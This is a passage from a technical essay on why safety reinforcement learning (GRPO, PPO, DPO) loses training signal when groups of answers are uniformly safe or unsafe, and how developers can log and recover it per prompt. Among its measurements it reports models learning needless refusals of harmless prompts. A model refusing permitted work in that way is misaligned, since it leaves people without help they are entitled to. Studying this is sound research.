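| Some safe, some unsafe | The first grader missed a difference |
| Opposite to the first grader's on every answer | One of the graders misjudges this kind of answer |

The second grader makes mistakes too. If it misjudges 5% of answers at random, it will give at least one wrong verdict in 34% of groups of eight, so a single odd verdict is weak evidence. People should read the disputed answers, along with a sample of the undisputed ones in case both graders have the same weakness.

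The same arithmetic applies to the original grader. Suppose the policy writes a group of eight fraudulent emails and the grader wrongly passes 5% of such emails. At least one email passes in about a third of these groups. If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +2.65. The log then shows a mixed group that appears to contain a rare safe answer, but the update makes fraud more likely. So it is worth re-scoring some mixed groups as well, especially those with a single "safe" rollout.

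Chen and colleagues checked finished models with several graders. For one model trained with ordinary GRPO, the average error rate, which combined harmful answers with needless refusals, was 15.5% according to the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3, 16.5% according to GPT-6 and 16.8% according to people. This close match supports the average, but the graders could still disagree about individual answers if their disagreements cancel out. An audit of training signal needs graders to agree on each answer, because a single verdict can determine whether a group has any signal.

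### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

A prompt can change the model even if the group's behaviour really was uniform and its rewards were equal, because the KL penalty still applies. So does the entropy bonus that some runs add, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more answers.

Chen and colleagues work out what these two terms do to a prompt that the model always answers unsafely. With every advantage at zero, the remaining objective is:

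J = −λ_KL · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ_H · H(π)

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly. The two λs are the weights the developers choose. The theorem assumes that all the answers within the policy's reach are unsafe and earn the same reward. Written out as sums over those answers, the objective becomes:

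J = λ_KL · Σ π log π_ref − (λ_KL + λ_H) · Σ π log π

Maximising this, with the probabilities adding up to one, gives:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^α / Σ π_ref(y′ | x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

If both weights are positive, α lies between 0 and 1. Raising probabilities to a power in this range and rescaling them brings them closer together, so the new distribution is flatter than the reference.

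In their experiments, Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so α is 0.5 and training replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales. Suppose the reference model answers the fake-charity request with a flood-relief appeal 90% of the time and a children's-hospital appeal 10% of the time. The ratio is 9 to 1, and its square root is 3 to 1, so the new probabilities are 75% and 25%. The model still writes a fraudulent appeal every time, but the appeals are more varied. Chen and colleagues did see unsafe answers become more diverse during training.

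Only the ratio of the weights affects this optimum. With both at 0.001, the optimum would be the same, but the pull towards it would be a thousand times weaker. Without the entropy bonus, α is 1 and the optimum is the reference model. The KL penalty then has no effect while the policy still matches the reference. If updates from other prompts begin to teach the model to refuse this one too, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model's fraudulent answers.

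The theorem describes the optimum for a single prompt, and a real run, where all prompts share the same weights, may never reach it. The theorem also assumes that every reachable answer is unsafe. If a refusal were reachable but rare, flattening the distribution would make it more likely too. The entropy bonus favours neither fraud nor refusals, and there are usually far more ways to write the email than the policy has begun to use.

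Even a small weight can be enough for the KL penalty to take over. In the test that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* ran on maths problems without any variation in reward, 190 in all, the penalty dominated the updates although its default weight in those experiments was only 0.001. The researchers concluded that such problems mainly restrain the policy and do little to improve it. (A problem with no correct answers in 512 attempts could still have a success rate of about 0.6%, so an occasional group of eight may have been mixed.)

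A prompt can therefore influence the final model without producing a reward signal. If the developers removed it and retrained, they would also remove its share of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, and the result might differ slightly. To see this influence, they need to log those terms separately from the reward. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) logged the KL distance, the entropy and the share of zero-variance groups at every step for three models trained on school maths problems. In one model, a substantial share of prompts eventually gave no reward signal. The reward curve alone couldn't have shown this, because it can level off either when training has converged or when the advantages have vanished.

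### Missing signal in PPO and DPO

In PPO, when every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the advantages are still nonzero until the value model learns to predict that reward, although the resulting gradients largely cancel on average. Suppose the policy always answers a fraud prompt with a fraudulent email and gets a reward of 0, while the value model predicts 0.6. Every email then gets an advantage of −0.6.

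As training continues, the value model improves. If each visit halves its error, the advantages go from −0.6 to −0.3 to −0.15, and after ten visits they are smaller than 0.001. In the log, it looks as if the prompt taught the model a lot at first and the model then mastered it, although every answer was fraudulent. For a prompt the model always refuses, the advantages start at +0.4 and fade in the same way. The theorem of Razin and colleagues depends on the spread of the rewards, and an auditor of a PPO run should look at that spread too. If the program samples only one answer per prompt at each step, the auditor will have to collect the rewards over several visits or sample more answers to the prompt from a saved copy of the model.

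In DPO no pair ever has exactly zero weight, so counting zeros finds nothing. According to the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived, each pair pushes the model in proportion to σ(−m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and m is the reward margin:

m = β · [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

Here β is a constant that the developers choose. The margin measures how far training has shifted the policy from the reference model towards the preferred answer. At a margin of 0 the weight is 0.5, and at a margin of 4 it is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. A pair with a large margin therefore contributes very little to the gradient, but a log that records only whether the pair's gradient was zero will count it as active.

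At the start of training, the policy is usually identical to the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, even pairs for requests the model already refuses every time. The initial weights therefore don't show which prompts the model needed to learn from.

The weight also doesn't reflect what the two answers contain. The update is the weight multiplied by β and by the difference between the directions of the preferred and rejected answers. If the answers were identical, that difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing, even at a weight of 0.5. More often, both answers refuse the fraud, and people preferred the more polite one. Such a pair can change the model's parameters a good deal, and any table sorted by risk category counts it as fraud training, but it trains the model to be polite. A pair of two fraudulent emails is worse, because it trains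 the model to write the preferred one. An auditor of a DPO run should therefore label both answers and count separately the pairs in which the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is not.

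## How much safety training is lost this way, and can it be recovered?

Chen and colleagues measured lost safety training most directly. They ran ordinary GRPO on harmful requests with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward was 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. About half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe, so all eight rewards were equal and provided no training signal.

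Chen and colleagues tracked three quantities during training. The share of groups in which every answer is unsafe shows whether the failures persist. The share of those groups whose advantages are all close to zero shows how often the reward doesn't correct the failures. The third quantity, semantic entropy, measures how much the unsafe answers vary in meaning. Eight rewordings of one fake-charity email would score lower than eight different scams. The researchers calculate semantic entropy from equal numbers of unsafe answers, so that it doesn't change merely because the model gives more or fewer of them.

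On difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high throughout training, while the semantic entropy of the answers rose. Someone who skimmed the saved answers might mistake this growing variety for learning. The entropy bonus probably caused much of the increase, so developers who train without the bonus may see a smaller one.

The losses also seem to be concentrated on particular prompts. In a later run on Qwen3-8B, about 24% of the training answers to harmful prompts were safe. If every prompt had that safe-response rate, only 11% of groups of eight would be all unsafe. The share in the earlier run was near one half, which suggests that the model sometimes refuses some prompts and almost never refuses others, though the comparison is rough because the two runs used different settings. If the prompts it almost never refuses share a topic, a few risk categories could account for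 most of the loss. We can't tell whether they do, because Chen and colleagues give only one figure for all harmful prompts together.

The training signal can also disappear because the model looks too safe. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced a safety run whose reward came close to its maximum within about 40 steps. Needless refusals kept rising until about step 100, apparently because the model had learned to refuse anything containing alarming words. After that the gradient became very small, so the training prompts taught the model little more, even though it still had to learn to tell a harmful request from a harmless one with the same vocabulary.

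### Evidence from mathematics

Most evidence on how often groups collapse, and nearly all evidence on how to fix the problem, comes from training on mathematics. He et al. define the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards are practically identical. They trained six Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight and found that the average rate ranged from 28% for the largest model (14 billion parameters) to 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion).

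These rates are surprisingly high, given that the team had picked 500 problems of medium difficulty to avoid uniform groups. During selection, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the six models, solved these problems 30–50% of the time. At those success rates, by the probability formula, at most 6% of groups should be uniform. In training, 25% were all wrong and 15% all right. Choosing prompts in advance for mixed answers didn't keep the groups mixed, either because success rates drifted during the run or because the selection test measured them under different conditions.

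The collapse rate also predicts a run's final accuracy. Across 245 runs with different model sizes, problem difficulties and group sizes, the average rate over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. A rate ten percentage points higher was associated with a final accuracy about three points lower. Collapse may not have caused the lower accuracy, since a weak model working on hard problems will have more all-wrong groups and also score lower. But the rate is easy to calculate, and a high value early on is a reason to investigate the run.

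Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found an even wider range in *No Prompt Left Behind*. In two maths runs, 30% to 99% of the prompts in a batch had uniform groups, depending on the stage of training.

Lost safety prompts should be easier to recover than lost maths problems, because the model can easily write a refusal but may be unable to solve the maths problem.

### Resampling until the groups are mixed

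DAPO replaces uniform groups with mixed ones by sampling more prompts, a method called dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), a study of this method, credits it with the largest share of DAPO's accuracy gains over GRPO, but also argues that the method uses rare correct answers to hard prompts inefficiently.

In a test by He and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 65.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark. Dropping the uniform groups without replacing them gave 67.1%, and dynamic sampling gave 68.3% but needed 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dynamic sampling has to draw far more prompts when mixed groups are rare. An 8-billion-parameter model that Le and colleagues trained solved only about 2% of its problems at first, and dynamic sampling had to draw about 50 times as many prompts as it used. On the hardest puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on visual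 Sudoku, 99.7% of the groups from a DAPO-trained model were uniform, and every answer in those groups was wrong.

Discarding prompts saves compute if the program can avoid sampling them. GRESO, a method that Le and colleagues used for comparison, predicts from a prompt's history whether its next group will be uniform, and skips the prompt if so. For the same number of updates to a small model, GRESO needed 1.6 times as many rollouts as GRPO, while dynamic sampling needed 2.5 times as many.

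Discarding prompts matters for an audit because it can remove nearly all of a risk category from training. Suppose 10% of the prompts concern fraud, and the model answers them safely one time in a thousand but answers all other prompts safely 30% of the time. With groups of eight answers, 0.8% of the fraud groups contain both safe and unsafe answers, compared with 94% of the others. After dynamic sampling, fraud makes up about 0.1% of the training batches. With 256 groups per batch, that is about one fraud group every four steps.

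Plain GRPO would give fraud prompts hardly any more signal than dynamic sampling does. But its log would show about 26 fraud groups in every batch, nearly all with a mean reward of zero, so someone might notice the problem. If a run with dynamic sampling logs only the groups it trains on, every logged group has mixed rewards and the run looks healthy.

Permanent filters are riskier. The Qwen team's filter ran once before training and dropped every prompt with eight uniform answers. It would remove about 92 of 100 fraud prompts that the model answers safely 1% of the time. *ReNCE* (2026), a method for reasoning tasks, permanently removes prompts once the model's success rate on them passes 80%. That is a sensible way to save compute in mathematics, but in safety training it could remove a fraud prompt while the model still helps with almost one request in five.

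A developer can keep a category of prompts from dropping out of training by giving it its own weight. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains image generators, uses rewards to adjust how often it samples each prompt, but also keeps a separate weight for each category. In safety training, such weights could guarantee that the program keeps sampling fraud prompts, but not that those prompts produce any training signal.

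### Larger groups

Rarer refusals take more rollouts to catch. For a 95% chance of at least one safe response, a prompt with a safe-response rate of 1% needs about 300 rollouts, and one with a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000. He et al. found that groups of six to eight rollouts used compute most efficiently on maths problems.

Giving rare successes more weight can help more than finding more of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which takes each reward's difference from the group's mean and divides it by that mean, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. If a model refuses once and writes seven fraudulent emails, the refusal gets an advantage of +7 instead of +2.65. In a maze-solving task, small models trained with MaxRL and 16 rollouts per maze did better than those trained with GRPO and 128 rollouts. But if every rollout fails, neither method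 changes the model.

Another option is to compare answers across prompts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts GRPO with an earlier set-up that sampled one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst. That set-up could train on a rare answer if it scored well against the whole pool, whereas GRPO can reinforce only what the model regularly produces for a given prompt. This limit can also protect a model, because GRPO is less likely to reinforce a harmful strategy that the model almost never tries.

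### Easier and harder prompts

If the model never answers a prompt safely, developers can try an easier version. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu et al., 2026) does this for questions that a small model gets wrong more than half the time. One easier version adds a correct answer from a larger model and one of the small model's own wrong answers to the question, without saying which is which. Another lists the small model's wrong answers, labeled as wrong. The small model then writes a new group of answers, and GRPO trains on them as usual.

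Their method also keeps hard questions in a replay buffer instead of filtering them out. The buffer brings them back until the model gets at least half of its answers right or newer questions replace them. For a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the average score on 16 image-understanding tests was 43.8 with GRPO alone, 45.5 with GRPO and the buffer, and 50.3 with the full method.

A safety version could add a sentence to the fraud prompt saying the request is harmful. The model would probably refuse more often, so its groups would be mixed. But the gradient would make refusal more likely when that sentence is present, and real fraudsters won't include it. The developers would have to test whether the refusals carry over to the original prompt.

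Another option is to use a curriculum that introduces hard prompts gradually. *AdaC-GRPO* trains on easier puzzles first, and when its model reached the hardest set, 54.7% of its groups were uniform, compared with 99.7% for DAPO. For safety training, a developer might start with crude scams that the model sometimes refuses and then move on to subtler ones.

When every answer is safe, training has nothing to correct, so the prompts need to be harder. *DeShortcut-Align* finds the words in harmful prompts that most strongly trigger refusals, then has another model write harmless prompts with the same words. A model that refuses whenever it sees "SQL injection" then loses reward on a question about defending a website. Combined with a second measure to reduce dependence on prompt formatting, this cut needless refusals by more than 58%.

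### Artificial advantages

Other methods keep the uniform groups and give their answers an artificial advantage. One is Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), by He and colleagues. If all eight answers are wrong, AVSPO adds up to eight made-up rewards between 0 and 0.1 before it calculates the mean and standard deviation. This raises the mean slightly above zero, so every real answer gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. If all eight are right, the made-up rewards are below 1, so every real answer becomes more likely.

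AVSPO needs no extra rollouts. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 58.6% to 67.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 65.0% to 74.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the larger model also scored higher with AVSPO (69.7%) than with GRPO (65.3%), but it had scored 86.3% before any of this training.

For a prompt that almost always draws a fraudulent email, there is a deeper problem. Making eight fraudulent emails less likely doesn't necessarily make a refusal more likely, because the probability can move to a ninth fraudulent email. He and colleagues prove that, ignoring clipping, the average update from an all-wrong group does raise the success rate. But their result can be rewritten as:

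average update = |A| · p · (average direction of the safe answers − average direction of the unsafe ones)

Here A is the advantage that all eight answers share, and its magnitude is at most 1. At p = 0.01, the factor in front of the bracket is therefore at most 0.01. In a group with one real refusal, GRPO's factor is 0.33, at least 33 times as large. The artificial advantage is thus least effective on the prompts where training is most needed. It still changes the probability of each email considerably, so most of the update is noise that shifts probability from one fraudulent email to another.

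RL-ZVP, the method of Le and colleagues, avoids giving every token in an answer the same push. Its advantage for the token at position t is:

- α · H(t) if every answer in the group is right
- −α · (H_max − H(t)) if every answer is wrong

H(t) is the policy's entropy at that point, H_max is the highest entropy in the answer, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. In a correct answer, the method mainly reinforces high-entropy tokens, because these often determine the course of the reasoning. In an incorrect answer, it penalises those tokens least, so that the model can still explore other routes from them.

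On six maths benchmarks, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 percentage points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. The entropy weighting appears to be essential. On three of the benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with the full method and 46.8% with GRPO. When Le and colleagues instead gave every token in a uniform group an advantage of +1 for right answers or −1 for wrong ones, it averaged 46.9%, almost the same as GRPO. They tested only tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and list safety among the open challenges.

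The benefit of reweighting prompts also depends on the model's starting point. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give extra weight to prompts with a low success rate, including those with no successes. In a number game, a model that began at 2.5% accuracy reached about 80% with this weighting and 74% with GRPO. The extra weight made no meaningful difference for models that had already learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and began at 30–40%. Safety training usually starts from a model that already refuses many requests, which resembles the second case, but the success rate in an individual risk category may still begin near zero.

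### Supervised safe answers

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning on a written refusal, which works even for an all-unsafe prompt.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, get the safe answers from the model itself. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then reasons about the harm and usually declines. Without the instruction, sampling can yield few acceptable refusals, for the same reason that GRPO struggles. The classifier Llama-Guard-3 removes any unsafe answers. The team then trains the model on the accepted answers, paired with the original prompts without the instruction, and on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

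On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested, this produced a safer model than GRPO in about one seventh of the time, with similar reasoning ability. The source of the answers matters a great deal, though. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B, the ThinkSafe method cut the average safety error from 19.6% to 4.5%. SafeChain, which uses safe answers from a larger model, raised it to 29.4%. (The average safety error is the mean of four rates: harmful answers on three benchmarks, and needless refusals on a set of harmless prompts called XSTest.)

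### Where Beacon's improvement comes from

Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds supervised safe answers and three other changes to GRPO. For every harmful prompt, it adds a term that makes a safe reference answer from the ThinkSafe data more likely. It also pairs the highest-scoring rollout in each group with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then keeps the three quarters of the pairs with the largest gaps in advantage. The reward depends on whether a prompt is harmful or benign, so that a safe but useless answer to a benign prompt scores badly. An extra KL penalty, applied only to benign prompts, keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on them.

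The average safety errors, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Supervised safe answers | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 24.9 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 6.3 |

Chen and colleagues also tried three general methods against advantage collapse on Qwen3-8B: GDPO, NGRPO and MDP-GRPO. These gave errors of 16.1%, 16.1% and 16.5%, slightly worse than plain GRPO. The researchers conclude that general fixes aren't enough for safety.

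That conclusion is plausible, given how little an artificial advantage does when p is near zero, but the experiment is weak support for it. The main runs used a reward model that gives continuous scores, not the 0-or-1 reward of the preliminary study. If the three methods used the same scores, few groups had exactly equal rewards, so a fix for equal rewards would rarely have applied. The methods also differ from GRPO by no more than about one percentage point, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. The experiment didn't include dynamic sampling, RL-ZVP or AVSPO.

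It is harder to say how much of Beacon's gain comes from recovered signal. On Qwen3-8B, Beacon's error is 13.6 points lower than GRPO's. Supervised training on the safe answers, without reinforcement learning, gives an error 11.0 points lower than GRPO's, about four fifths of Beacon's improvement. Supervision alone could therefore explain most of the improvement on the two Qwen3 models.

On the two DeepSeek models, supervised training did worse than GRPO, and Beacon did much better than either. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO had a 25.6% rate of needless refusals, which Beacon cut to 0.4%. Part of the gain there therefore comes from better treatment of benign prompts, not from recovering lost signal on harmful ones.

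Chen and colleagues also removed parts of Beacon one at a time on Qwen3-8B. The error was 4.7% without the safe reference answers and 5.4% without the filter on rollouts. At face value, Beacon gets most of its improvement over GRPO even without those answers. But the filter can't create a contrast in a group whose rewards are all equal, so this improvement can't come from such groups. It more likely comes from the new reward and from giving more weight to existing contrasts.

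The same test casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues point out that adding the reference answers to the filter raised the share of safe training answers from 24% to 50%. But adding the new reward and the extra KL penalty without the reference answers also raised it to 50%.

At least one of these figures can't be right as labelled. With only the filter and the reference answers, the reported safety error is 2.4% and the rate of needless refusals is 14.4%. If the safety error is the average of four rates, including needless refusals, it must be at least 3.6%. The complete method's 1.9% does match the four-rate average, so the table seems to mix two measures.

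Llama-Guard-3 both selected the safe reference answers and judged the finished models, which could favour any method trained on those answers. When people judged the Qwen3-8B models instead, the error rates were almost the same, at 1.9% for Beacon and 4.9% for supervised training.

A developer could use three training runs to test whether safe reference answers help by recovering lost signal or simply by adding supervision. The first would use plain GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward to identify the harmful prompts that gave only all-unsafe groups. The second would add safe reference answers for those prompts alone, and the third would add the same number of answers for harmful prompts that had given mixed groups. If the benefit comes from recovering lost signal, the second run should produce a safer model than the third, with most of the improvement on requests like the ones GRPO had failed to correct.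 Beacon adds a reference answer for every harmful prompt, whether or not its group was mixed, so its results can't distinguish the two explanations.

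## How can developers record the training signal of each prompt?

That experiment starts from a list of the harmful prompts that produced only all-unsafe groups. Ordinary training logs don't contain this list because they report averages over a batch, so developers have to keep a separate record for each prompt. A file of rewards takes the least computation. Developers can also measure how much each prompt contributed to the weight updates, which takes more.

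### What training libraries log

Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs the average reward, the fraction of samples in zero-variance groups, the share of tokens affected by clipping and the standard deviation of the rewards. Each is a single number for the whole batch. The standard deviation is easy to misread because the trainer doesn't calculate it within groups. If the model always refuses half of the prompts and always helps with the other half, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for 0-or-1 rewards, but no group gives any training signal.

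verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a library for training image generators, lists two better statistics. One is the share of prompts in the batch whose rewards have no spread, and the other is the average of the groups' standard deviations. According to the documentation, a falling average usually gives warning before the share of zero-spread groups jumps. Both are still batch averages, and neither separates groups that always succeed from groups that always fail. The same goes for the advantage collapse rate of He and colleagues, which costs nothing to calculate, since GRPO needs every group's standard deviation anyway.

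The training program has a value for each prompt but keeps only the average. Storing the individual values would take little space. A run with the batch size of *Nemotron 3 Super* produces 4,096 rewards per step, which take up 16 kilobytes, so the rewards from a thousand steps fit in 16 megabytes.

Developers using Hugging Face's trainer can record each prompt's training signal without editing the trainer. They can supply their own reward function, which receives the prompts, the answers, the current state of the run and any extra columns in the dataset, such as a risk category. A few lines in that function can write every reward to a file, along with the prompt's identity and category and the training step.

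The trainer can also save a sample of prompts and answers. This option is off unless developers turn it on, and it then saves only every tenth step by default. At the default interval, if each prompt comes up four times at random steps, about 66% of the prompts will never appear in the sample.

### A record of rewards

For each visit to a prompt, the record needs only a few entries:

| Entry | Why it is useful |
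|---|---|
| Prompt, risk category and step | Links the visits to one prompt |
| Every reward in the group | Allows later recalculation of the other figures |
| Mean reward | Separates uniform success from uniform failure |
| Raw standard deviation | Helps to separate real differences from grader noise |
| All safe, all unsafe or mixed | Shows whether the behaviour itself varied |
| Summed absolute advantage | Shows how strongly the rewards pushed |
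| Whether the trainer used the group | Reveals prompts that dynamic sampling discarded |

The safe-or-unsafe labels should come from a separate check of the answers, not from the rewards. Counting a prompt's entries gives its number of visits.

The summed absolute advantage needs more explanation. A plain sum of a group's advantages is always zero, and the sum of their squares is close to the group size G for almost any group with varied rewards. The sum of absolute values does vary. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, prove that with 0-or-1 rewards it is:

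Σ|Aᵢ| = 2G√(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of rewarded answers in the group. For a group of eight, the total is 8.0 with four safe answers, 5.3 with one, and 0 with none or all eight.

These totals are comparable only within one algorithm and one kind of grader. Dai and colleagues' method divides by the mean absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation, so the total is exactly G for every group whose scores vary. With ordinary GRPO, the eight refusals whose scores differed only in the third decimal would get a total of 6.5, more than a group with one real refusal and seven fraudulent emails. The raw standard deviation of the refusals' scores is 0.0012, against 0.33 for the other group, so developers need to record both the total and the raw standard deviation.

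### Three prompts over four visits

Suppose a developer trains on three fraud prompts with groups of eight and a 0-or-1 reward, and all three come up in the same four batches. The prompts ask for a fake-charity email, a forged cheque and a pitch for an investment scam. The first three rows of this invented example give the number of safe answers at each visit:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Summed absolute advantage |
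|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake charity | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 14.9 |
| Forged cheque | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Investment scam | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.3 |
| *Share of zero-variance groups* | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | |
| *Average standard deviation* | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 | |

A developer who looked only at visit 4 would see no signal from any prompt. The charity and cheque prompts would look identical, with eight refusals each, although the model was still writing the charity email at the start of the run and had refused the cheque prompt throughout. A developer who looked only at visit 1 would list the investment scam as a prompt without signal and miss the refusal two visits later.

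The batch statistics don't help much either. The share of zero-variance groups stays at 67% for the first three visits, although the signal comes from the charity prompt in the first two and the investment scam in the third. The average standard deviation falls steadily, as we would expect from verl-omni's documentation, but it doesn't show which prompt is responsible.

Real runs change this much too. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* reports that when phone-operating models were trained, the share of advantages with a magnitude below 0.01 rose from 14% at the start to 48% later on. A record of only the first few steps would therefore have made the training data look far more useful than it was by the end.

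### From advantages to gradients

An advantage multiplies a rollout's gradient, so the advantage total leaves out how long those gradients are and whether they point the same way. A closer measure of training signal is the length, or norm, of the prompt's own gradient. The developer multiplies this length by the learning rate at each step and adds up the results:

signal(x) = Σₛ ηₛ · ‖gₛ(x)‖

Here ηₛ is the learning rate at step s, and gₛ(x) is the part of the batch's gradient that comes from prompt x:

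gₛ(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ · ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢₜ)

The sums run over the prompt's rollouts i and their tokens t. The probability of each token yᵢₜ depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it, so it is 1 if the policy hasn't changed since. The factor mᵢₜ is 0 for tokens that the trainer leaves out and 1 for all others. N is a scaling constant, which Hugging Face sets by default to the number of tokens in the batch.

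The gradients of different rollouts can cancel, so Dai and colleagues use the advantage total as an upper bound on the size of a prompt's update. They argue that it is also a good approximation, but its accuracy depends on how much the safe and unsafe answers differ. In Bay and Yearick's formula, a mixed group's gradient is proportional to the difference between the average directions of its safe and unsafe answers. If the two averages are equally long, the gradient reaches the bound when they point in opposite directions, 71% of the bound when they are at right angles, and only 22% when they nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.9.

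The gradient's length can help developers check whether large advantages come from noise in the grader. Eight refusals in slightly different words probably have similar gradient directions, so if the reward model's noise gives them large positive and negative advantages, much of their effect will cancel out. The gradient would then be unusually short for an advantage total of 6.5.

Some answers also have larger gradients than others, even before the advantage multiplies them. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) relies on this difference. It calculates a gradient norm for every answer inside a GRPO run and ranks the answers to each prompt by it, treating a smaller norm as a sign of a better answer.

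The trainer may also leave out tokens that the advantage total counts. Clipping does this when the trainer uses the same answers for several updates, though Hugging Face's trainer makes only one by default. When a separate program generates the answers for speed, the trainer by default drops a whole answer if it assigns that answer more than three times the probability that the generating program did. A group's only refusal, with its advantage of +2.65, could therefore be missing from the update even though the reward file counted it.

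Answer length also affects the training signal. By default, Hugging Face's trainer gives every token in the batch the same weight, so a 500-token fraudulent email contributes ten times as many terms to the loss as a 50-token refusal. The original GRPO formula instead divides each answer's contribution by its length. Switching between these methods changes the gradients but not the advantages.

In the example with three prompts, suppose the learning rates at the four visits are 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 millionths. The charity prompt's gradients have lengths of 0.12 and 0.10 at its two mixed visits. The investment scam's gradient has a length of 0.50 at its one mixed visit, because the model almost never writes that refusal, and unlikely tokens tend to have long gradients. In millionths, the charity prompt's gradient total is 1.0 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.20, and the investment scam's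 is 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. The investment scam has the larger gradient total even though the charity prompt had nearly three times its advantage total.

Even this figure only approximates the movement of the weights. Hugging Face's trainer shrinks the gradient of the whole batch to a length of 1 whenever it is longer, so developers should scale down each prompt's recorded share by the same factor. Adam then rescales the gradient separately for each weight, based on that weight's recent history. If the run has a KL penalty, developers have to leave its gradient out of the measurement.

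### Finding the length without building the gradient

Ordinary training does not calculate a separate gradient for each prompt. It sums the gradient over all the tokens in a batch in one operation, and when several processors share the batch, they add their results together. *ZEMA* (2026), which proposes an optimizer, explains why statistics about individual examples require extra work. Developers have to sum the gradient separately for each example and take the measurements before the processors combine their gradients, because the combined gradient no longer contains the differences between examples.

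Storing the separate gradients isn't practical. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, a single gradient takes about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The best-known way to measure the length of each prompt's gradient without storing the gradient comes from research on differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. Private training shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, so it needs each gradient's length but not the separate gradients. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduced ghost clipping, a shortcut for computing these lengths in language models.

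Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. For each token t, training already produces the layer's input, aₜ, and the gradient with respect to the layer's output, gₜ. The gradient of the weight matrix is the sum over tokens of gₜ multiplied by aₜ, where every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other. Its squared length is:

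‖gradient‖² = Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(gₜ · gᵤ)

Both sums run over all the tokens, and the dots are dot products, so the program never has to build the matrix. For example, a small layer might process two tokens with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and output gradients (2, 1) and (1, 0). The four terms are 5, 2, 2 and 2, which add up to 11. The matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 0), and the squares of its entries also add up to 11.

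The program repeats this for every layer and adds the squared lengths. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that the sum assumes the layers' contributions are separate. Some models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to predict the next token. The two contributions to that matrix can reinforce or cancel each other, and adding their squares does not account for this.

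Long texts are a bigger problem, because the formula compares every token with every other token. According to *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022), the shortcut saves memory only if twice the square of the number of tokens is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. For a layer of 8,192 by 2,048 weights, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. One answer usually fits, but the prompt's gradient is a sum over its whole group of eight answers. To capture how the answers' gradients cancel, the formula has to treat all eight as one long text. Eight answers of 512 tokens make 4,096 tokens, which is over the limit.

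Random projection avoids the comparison between tokens. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, multiply the output gradients by a random matrix that compresses thousands of numbers per token into k numbers. They then build the much smaller gradient that results. Its squared length equals the true one on average. Their formulas give these rough costs for the 8,192-by-2,048 layer with k = 32:

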